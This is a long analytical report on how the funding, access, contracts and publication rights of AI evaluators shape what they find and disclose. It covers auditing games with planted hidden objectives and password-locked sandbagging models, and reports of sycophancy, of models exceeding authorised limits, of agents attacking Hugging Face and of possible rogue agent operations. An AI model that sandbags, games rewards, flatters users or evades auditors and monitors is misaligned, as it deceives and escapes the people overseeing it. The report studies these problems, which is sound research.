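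Since both groups had the same files and the same fee, neither access nor the amount of pay can explain the gap. But no group worked for a neutral client, so the prosecution experts may have scored too high, the defence experts too low, or both. The lawyer also tailored his talk to his supposed side, and experts may have responded to hearing one side's case rather than to working for that side. An AI evaluator hired and briefed by a developer faces both influences.

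Later experiments have produced less consistent results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. They randomly assigned each participant to the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Participants rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100. Average ratings were lowest in the defence groups, but the differences weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

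The two groups differed more clearly in the evidence they chose as most important. Participants working for the defence picked more items that undermined the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer did, although the effect was small (*p* = 0.047). This distinction is useful for AI evaluation because a report can reach a defensible conclusion and still leave out much of the evidence against it. Half the participants also had to compare rival explanations in a structured table, a method intelligence analysts use to avoid bias, but this made no significant difference to either measure.

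Otzipka and Volbert's participants, over half of them students, earned a few euros for an online task that took about half an hour. They had much less reason to identify with a client than Murrie's professionals. Still, Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier studies that tried to induce bias with the same letters, and only one succeeded. The effect seems real in some settings, but which side an evaluator is on doesn't reliably shift their conclusion.

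Evaluators also choose whom they work for. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take capital cases from the defence, or from the defence and the court, but not from the prosecution. These 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. If people worried about AI prefer to join nonprofits and people less worried prefer to join developers or their contractors, the two groups could report differently even if neither employer influenced them. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning evaluators to employers at random.

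### Sponsored research

Medicine has far more data on the effects of who pays, but funders weren't randomly assigned to studies. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled comparisons between industry-sponsored drug and device studies and those with other funders. The industry-sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. But companies decide which products to test and what to compare them with, so part of the gap may come from better products or easier comparisons.

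Researchers can favour a result even when nobody pays them to. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* covers 240 trials in 30 meta-analyses, and compares trials by researchers who already believed that one therapy was superior with trials by researchers who didn't. Odds ratios were 1.31 times as favourable to the preferred therapy in trials by believers (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). This difference may not be bias, since believers may have picked therapies that work better or delivered them with more skill. But if belief does bias results, paying AI evaluators from a neutral fund won't remove every bias. Evaluators may still be committed to a view, such as a donor-funded evaluator who believes that AI is dangerous or a developer's employee who believes that the product is safe.

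### Varying access to AI models

Researchers can vary access to an AI model much more easily than they can vary an evaluator's employer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) explains why access should matter. An evaluator with only black-box access must search for failures largely by trial and error. One with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input are likely to cause a failure, and can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Training data and internal documents can point to problems that no test would have covered. The paper bases this argument on what the techniques can do, not on an experiment with auditors.

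In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an influential early example. The researchers taught a model about flaws in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others, though its training hadn't rewarded it for doing so. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

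The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all uncovered the hidden objective, while the fourth team, which had neither, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can more easily interpret. The result agrees with Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team had limited access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, its failure doesn't show which of them mattered.

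Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, avoided a difference in skill between teams by giving one team two levels of access in turn. A model sandbags when it conceals how capable it is. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

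In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three normal models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. It then identified the sandbagger it had missed, but its score of two out of five was no better than it would have got by accusing every model.

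The second phase was more useful than its score suggests. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so the blue team couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart. Training access therefore gave the team a better estimate of what the models could do, but didn't reliably show which ones were sandbagging. To someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, estimating its ability matters more than knowing whether it was sandbagging.

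Taylor and colleagues' comparison also has weaknesses. By the second phase, the blue team had already studied the same models for up to 160 person-hours, so some of its progress could have come from the extra time. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, counting those from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. They also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to restore in a model with a password than in one that conceals them in pursuit of a goal.

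In the practice game, the red team made little effort to hide the faults. Reading transcripts and trying prompts was mostly enough to find them within 40 person-hours, although one sandbagger went undetected. Those methods failed in the main game, after the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. Deeper access therefore seems to matter most when somebody has worked to hide the fault. Taylor and colleagues note that their setup resembles a malicious developer trying to fool its evaluators, and that accidental faults may be easier to find.

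*AuditBench* (2026) makes a larger comparison, with AI agents in place of human auditors. It gave an automated investigator different sets of tools to find hidden behaviours planted in 56 language models. The investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other AI models to write varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internals helped in some cases. But tools that performed well when researchers tested them alone often failed to improve the investigator's results.

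These results are compatible with those of Marks and colleagues. Their human teams could search the training data as well as use tools for reading the model's internals, and an expert may get more from such tools than an automated investigator does. But *AuditBench* suggests that access helps evaluators only to the extent that they can use it.

Some planted faults are also much easier to find than others. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against discovery made auditing harder still. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent had 15 turns to identify a bias planted in a model. Its success with black-box methods correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily the model displayed the bias. A high detection rate may therefore mean that the faults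 were easy to find. Comparing two evaluators on the same models is still fair, but the gap between them could be quite different on better-hidden faults.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat reform relied on measurements that someone else could repeat. Backcheckers went to the same outlet or chimney, followed the same procedure and took a second reading. A second evaluator can check some AI evaluations in the same way, for example by rerunning a fixed set of questions to catch an invented score. But no instrument can measure the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon or deceive its developer.

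A backcheck can also miss the same faults as the first evaluator. Pollution auditors worked from a fixed list of pollutants, so the main danger was that they would skip or falsify a measurement. AI evaluators, however, have to decide what to look for. If both evaluators run the same narrow test, their scores will agree even if both have missed a fault. The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence that the terms an auditor works under affect how honestly and carefully they carry out a defined task, but weaker evidence about how widely they would search for faults.

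The forensic experiments are more relevant to how evaluators interpret results. In Murrie and colleagues' study, which side hired an expert mattered more on the tool that required more judgement. An AI evaluator probably needs even more judgement to decide whether an alarming transcript shows a real danger or a broken test. But a lawyer told the forensic experts which side they were on, while a commissioned AI evaluator may see its role as neutral. That difference and the inconsistent results of later studies are reasons not to expect an effect of the same size.

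Copying the whole Gujarat scheme for AI would be difficult. The researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year, and each audit cost about $900 and took three days on site. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and they need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books. Paying evaluators from a pool and checking their work would be easier to copy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and they propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Nobody has tested either idea on AI evaluators.

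Planted faults could make such a test possible. The organisers could give all evaluators the same altered models, tell a random half that the developer will choose who gets the next contract and the rest that a lottery will decide, then count the faults each group reports. If the lottery raised the detection rate from 30% to 50%, the organisers would need about 90 separate audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Taylor and colleagues allowed 240 person-hours for five models in their main game, or 48 per model. At that rate, 180 audits would take more than 8,600 person-hours. AI agents could do the audits much more cheaply, but the experiment would need human evaluators because AI agents have no clients to lose.

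## What published documents show about who tests, who funds and what is reported

Without an experiment of that kind, most of the general evidence about AI evaluators comes from reading and counting what they and the developers publish. Researchers can cover hundreds of documents this way, and others can check their counts. But a document records what somebody chose to write down, which can differ a lot from what they tested.

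### Counting evaluators and their funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. The cards cite 519 evaluations, 68% of them internal. That is an average of about seven evaluations per card, roughly two of them from outside the company.

Most tests would be expected to be internal, since the Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment as a complement to developers' own safety work. The 68% internal share is also a poor measure of depth, because one of the 519 entries could be an automated question set that ran overnight and another could be a month of expert red-teaming. Developers write the cards, so they choose which outside evaluations to cite and can omit their own tests. The true internal share could therefore be higher or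 lower than 68%.

There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in several developers' cards. Some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. As a group, the evaluators get most of their funding from the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

Some funders would recur by chance, so the paper compares the observed concentration with what chance alone would produce. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 evaluators each drew two funders at random from a list of 50. The most frequent funder would typically support three or four of them, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a funder that supported ten. The real concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce, but the test doesn't show why. Perhaps few funders care about AI evaluation. Whatever the cause, several evaluators could lose support at once if one funder changed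 its priorities, and they may share that funder's view of which risks matter.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The fund would resemble the central pool in the Gujarat experiment and make evaluators less dependent on a few donors. But nearly all the money would come from the companies under assessment, so the evaluators' independence would depend heavily on who controlled the fund.

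A funding map can include only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI models, promises in *Support Us* to disclose its research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It also says that it invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, which a list of its funders would not show.

### Scoring what developers and outsiders report

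Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at how much detail documents contain on seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute because those deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

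Their sample has two parts. One is the material that developers published with 186 model releases. The other is 248 sources that appeared after release, of which 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the remaining 20, developers tested both their own models and other companies'. Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each topic:

| Score | What the report contains |
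|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the topic, or only generic remarks |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for the problem |
| 2 | Concrete information, such as a score on a named benchmark, but little about the method |
| 3 | Enough about the method and its limits for a reader to understand or repeat the test |

Apple is a simple example because it has only one release in the sample. It scored 2 for bias and 2 for sensitive content, meaning that readers could find concrete information but not a full account of the method. It scored 1 each for environmental and financial costs. A developer can earn a 1 on those two topics just by giving technical details, such as chip type and running time, that would let others estimate the cost. Apple scored 0 for unequal performance, privacy and labour. Its scores total 6, an average of 0.86 across the seven topics.

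The scores measure disclosure, and Reuel and colleagues say they didn't assess the quality of the evaluations. If Apple had described its bias test fully, its bias score would have risen from 2 to 3 and its average to 1.0, without any further testing. If it had tested privacy for months and published nothing, it would still have scored 0 for privacy.

The scores are fairly reliable measures of disclosure. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring, and on 390 items that two of them scored independently, they agreed exactly 85% of the time and to within one point 96% of the time. Some of the researchers work at Hugging Face, one of the developers in the sample, but its average of 0.43, against 0.56 for industry as a whole, shows no obvious sign of favouritism.

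### How large the gap really is

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64. Much of that gap comes from how the two samples were built. A release report is scored on all seven topics, including those it never mentions. An outside study was included because a search for one of the topics found it, and it doesn't get a 0 for topics it leaves out.

The published totals allow a rough correction that excludes zeros, which made up 873 of the 1,302 scores for release reports. The remaining scores average about 1.7, which halves the gap with outsiders. The same calculation gives an average of a little over 2 for reports that developers published after release. Reuel and colleagues also found these later reports more comprehensive, although there were too few for firm conclusions. When developers do publish on a topic, the gap with outsiders is therefore much smaller than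 in the headline figures.

Part of the remaining gap may exist because nobody requires release reports to include their methods, while a peer reviewer would probably reject a paper that left them out. The outside sources were peer-reviewed, except for leaderboards and papers that team members added.

The gap also varies by topic. The last column of the table below comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between countries, developers and years. A figure of 38 means that the odds of scoring above any given level were 38 times as high for an outside report as for a developer's own. The figures in this column include the developers' zeros, so they overstate the difference just as the averages do.

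| Topic | Release reports scoring 0 | Outside results | Odds of a higher score, outsiders relative to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 | 38 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 | 51 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 | 106 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 | 18 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 | 94 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 | 9 |
| Labour | 92% | 0 | no comparison |

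Just over half of the outside results concern sensitive content, which anyone can test by typing requests into a chatbot. None concern labour, because an outsider can't see what a developer pays its data labellers. Environmental and financial costs, where the gap is smallest, also depend on facts that developers hold, such as how much computing power they used. The outsiders' advantage is largest where public access is enough and shrinks or disappears where they need the developer's records. Independence alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since the outsiders were presumably just as independent on every topic.

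Outsiders also choose which models to examine. The sample has 134 outside results on sensitive content for Alibaba's models and 127 for Google's, but only one each for several smaller developers. A high average score for outside reports does not help someone who wants to know about a model that no outsider has tested.

In one of the study's interviews, an employee who works on model design at an American company said that sensitive content gets very intensive evaluation, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet those companies' release reports averaged only 1.29 and 1.33 on that topic. If the employee is right, the scores are low because the companies reported little of the testing they did.

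Published reports would be better evidence of how deeply a system was examined if they described the test conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that an evaluation report should cover the auditor's identity, the scope and methods, the auditor's resources and access, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work.

### What developers leave out, and why

Developers have reported less over time on some topics, most clearly on environmental impact. The four releases in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on that topic, and the eleven in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Because these averages mix different developers, Reuel and colleagues also followed individual companies from one release to the next. Meta reported well on bias for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.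 But the average for bias across all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

The fall in environmental reporting is informative because developers had already shown they could report this information. For privacy and labour, they can more plausibly say that good measures don't exist.

To find out why reports omit so much, the researchers interviewed ten people in autumn 2025: five from companies, two from nonprofits, two from universities and one from a civil society organisation. Several said companies consider their reputation when deciding what to report. An employee at a company in Canada said the environment had become a "touchy subject", and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. An American employee said their company downplays bias "given the current political climate". A university researcher said companies pay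 attention to toxic content because they see it as a greater threat to their reputation than bias or unequal performance.

Others gave practical reasons. One said that most of the topics had no meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones takes a lot of time, and another mentioned a shortage of research staff. Both explanations are probably partly true, but a company with a commercial reason to measure something would find the staff.

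The American employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that is typical, commercial incentives determine which tests companies run as well as which results they publish, and some of the zeros reflect questions that nobody inside the company investigated. This fits the small model of effort, in which an evaluator with nothing to gain from a finding doesn't search for it.

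Ten interviews can't show what is typical. The researchers found the interviewees through their professional contacts and those contacts' acquaintances, and showed them charts of the trends before asking them to explain the trends. Someone who has just seen a chart of declining reports may offer a plausible reason without knowing what happened at any particular company.

Developers sometimes publish results that were missing at release, but only after customers have already chosen which models to use. OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results for it a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also came out about six to eighteen months after release.

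### Who designs the test and who runs it

Even a detailed report may not reveal who controlled the evaluation. To find out, Adan and colleagues coded documents about twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint tests by national AI institutes. They distinguished two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test, which tasks and metrics to use, and how to analyse the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access needed for the evaluation.

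Three researchers coded each African project independently and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. They used descriptive labels instead of numbers. They coded infrastructure mainly by whether a provider could withdraw the resources before the funded period ended. They treated a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control and a technology company's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

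Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, ran its own speech-recognition benchmark on about 20 hours of processor time paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. Adan and colleagues coded authority over both design and infrastructure as African-led and rated the project's independence as high. The African research community Masakhane designed a benchmark called Uhura, but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues coded its design authority as African-led, its infrastructure authority as external and its independence as partial.

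Eight of the twelve projects had an African evaluator who took part in testing models:

| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-led | African-led | Sunbird, SAfriSenti | High |
| African-led | Partial | Lelapa | Partial |
| African-led | External | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Partial | External | Kenya in the 2025 test of AI agents | Minimal |
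| External | External | Kenya in the 2025 multilingual test | None |

Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues warn that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also present it as a pattern in a few cases, not a statistical result. The table can't show that Sunbird searched harder for faults than Masakhane, because nobody measured that.

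Independence here also means something narrower than freedom from the developer. Lelapa, a South African company, was benchmarking InkubaLM, its own model, which it had trained using free Microsoft credits. This report classes that as an internal evaluation. An evaluator that controls all the processors it uses could still want its own product to do well.

Controlling the infrastructure for a study doesn't have to be expensive. The SAfriSenti team used its universities' hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding, though its reliance on volunteer annotators limited the scale. Researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed another study, using ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. They used a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of hardware can't explain why the African partners didn't run the study.

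Adan and colleagues coded the role of each of the ten member institutes in each joint test it joined, which gave 29 records. In all three tests, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Canada is richer than Kenya, but it also has no documented role in running a model in any of them. It translated, annotated and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. National wealth therefore doesn't fully explain who gets to run the tests, although the documents don't show whether Canada wanted a larger role.

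Participants with little control still found faults. In the multilingual test, which Singapore ran on its own platform, the Kiswahili results showed models adding a disclaimer and then giving part of a harmful answer. But in the later test of AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had speakers who could spot bad scores in Kiswahili, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring. No Indian institute took part. Adan and colleagues say it's impossible to tell from the records whether this division of control caused the scoring problems.

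## Reporting lines, contracts and the right to publish

When a developer's own staff evaluate its AI systems, the company's management can overrule them. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board, which has a Safety and Security Committee, can reverse the decision.

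Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They shared their conclusions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework, plans for handling a dangerous capability go to internal councils for approval. At all three companies, the evaluation team advises more senior people, who make the decision.

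Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also usually hold equity in their companies, which Reuters describes as seeking trillion-dollar valuations. As an illustration, suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of it. If reporting a fault delays a release and lowers the company's value by 1%, the evaluator loses $20,000. If staying silent leads to an incident that lowers the value by 10%, the evaluator loses $200,000. The evaluator then benefits financially from reporting only if the chance of such an incident is above 10%. Equity would therefore discourage reporting a 1% chance of disaster, and it gives the evaluator no financial reason to report harm to outsiders that doesn't hurt the company. Google DeepMind's staff own shares in a much larger business, so a delay to one model should matter less to them. No published study appears to have measured whether equity changes what AI evaluators report.

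Equity has affected what staff could say after leaving an AI company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that under OpenAI's exit documents, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity this way, and it released former staff from the agreements.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In an account published that May, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. The company had no release test for sycophancy. Managers decided to release the update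 based on the positive results, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

OpenAI's managers overruled its testers, but the testers had only an impression to go on, and the measurements pointed the other way. Freedom to publish might not have helped much, since the testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI later promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

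The second decision was the opposite. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A simple theory of captured insiders wouldn't predict that a company would give up a product launch because of its own evaluations.

Management made the final decision both times, so the reporting line can't explain why the outcomes differed. In the second case, the evidence was more specific and the expected loss from a missed fault, *sL* in the small model of effort, was higher. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another incident involving a model that exceeded its authority would have been very damaging. Internal evaluation may therefore work best just after a public failure and be easiest to overrule when nothing has gone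 wrong for a while.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, with the state's attorney general citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the lawsuit could make public internal records of whom managers overruled. Without such records, the public mostly hears about a disputed release when it goes badly.

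### What the contracts have allowed

Outside evaluators don't report to the developer's managers, but they sign contracts with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints extracts from several of its agreements. One lets evaluators use their work for research and academic publication on three conditions:

- The use isn't commercial.
- It doesn't disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission.
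- OpenAI has reviewed and approved the publication in writing.

The definition of confidential information covers the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator bound by all of this would need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. In one extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

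Under the rule about unreleased models, test results become easier to publish if the company releases the model, but if it shelves the model because the results were alarming, the model and its outputs stay non-public. Outsiders who had tested a model like GPT-6.1 Astra under these terms would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish the results, even though the public has good reason to want to know about such a model.

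OpenAI says it reviews outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. It offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors can still hope to win another contract by doing so.

Developers can also influence methods without any contractual right to set them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks those testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, the company's coding-agent software, and says OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on elicitation. Following that advice probably makes the tests deeper, but the evaluator then learns how to test the product partly from the company that sells it.

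METR refuses fees, but these questions still apply to it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the terms of METR's September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. METR worked unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, so both sides had to accept every sentence. The summary covered the model's ability to speed up AI research and expressly left out whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals.

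Readers are better served when the evaluator sees what the developer removed. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR reported that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It judged, with a reservation about one passage, that disclosing the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving public understanding of the risk. Readers therefore did not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone, though they still had to trust METR.

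### Testimony from an evaluator

Contracts show what a developer may do, but not how an evaluator behaves when it wants to be invited back. The best evidence of that behavior is a footnote in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR read its internal models' raw reasoning text and answered questions about how it used and monitored those models.

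The companies decided which non-public facts from METR's private reports to them could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies had to review and approve certain reports.

The footnote also lists the concessions: a company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced its departure. If six companies had started and two had left after seeing their private reports, readers would have seen the same four names. Nothing suggests that this happened. But leaving unannounced lets a company with bad results avoid publication, which is the kind of hidden selection that Sangiorgi and Spatt found harmful in credit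 ratings.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says some details supporting its key claims were removed without notice to readers.

METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. It had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

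METR had no reason to invent these admissions, since they make its own report look weaker. They are direct evidence that an evaluator can soften its reporting to protect its access even when it takes no fee. The small model predicts this when *qV*, the expected loss from the relationship ending, is above zero. It's harder to say how much the public lost, because leaving out a claim that is hard to defend is often good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions, including the unwelcome one that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue operations. The footnote also concerns what METR reported and how it set up the exercise, and doesn't show that METR's staff searched less thoroughly.

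METR gave a similar account later in the year, after investigating the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The two organisations said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to edit their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. According to Reuters, they also said that their judgement calls had taken account of the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator might therefore soften a report to protect other evaluators' future access as well as its own.

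Evaluators with deep access don't necessarily have the right to publish what they find. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Someone who judged the review by its published results would underestimate its depth.

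### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators and said the evaluators would control their own findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

In October, however, two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as of the 5th, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take what they learned to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential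 information without the company's consent.

Anthropic told Reuters that the claim didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

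These replies don't directly contradict the sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company can heavily influence a report through redactions without approving the full text. OpenAI's description of its standard practice is harder to reconcile with its monitoring exercise that summer, when the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions independently. The description also differs from the contracts OpenAI had published in 2025, which required written approval, so its policy may have changed since then.

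One source told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic published terms that gave METR much of what evaluators had asked for. Press attention may have helped. More than 200 researchers had also signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. But the talks were reportedly progressing before the story appeared, so the order of events doesn't show what changed Anthropic's position.

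### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilots

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of terms for Anthropic's outside evaluators. Lowest-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier adds access close to an employee's.

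SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. METR is in the top tier, and six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

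Under the tiers, an evaluator has to earn publication rights. A company can reasonably want to work with an evaluator before trusting it with secrets. But promotion to a higher tier brings better access and more freedom to publish, and the company decides who is promoted, so an evaluator hoping to move up has a strong reason not to upset it. A critical report from the lowest tier would be especially informative, because the evaluator would have risked its chance of promotion by writing it.

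Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September and pays for its work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide notes that evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In the small model, the client's value *V* would include the whole partnership as well as the evaluation fee. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust them. Nobody has shown that Faculty has been lenient with Anthropic. The terms on access and reporting were still unsettled when Anthropic announced the arrangement.

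OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them during training, tests and internal use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence for them.

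Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the tester didn't intend). Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each embedded person and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

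Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Embedded evaluators are most useful for studying systems outsiders can't reach, so the restriction covers the part of the work that nobody else could do. The full findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which also oversees the company's internal evaluators. Transluce can appeal directly to the committee in a dispute over access or redactions.

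The table compares the main arrangements. METR's policy of taking no compensation for risk assessments applies to all of its rows.

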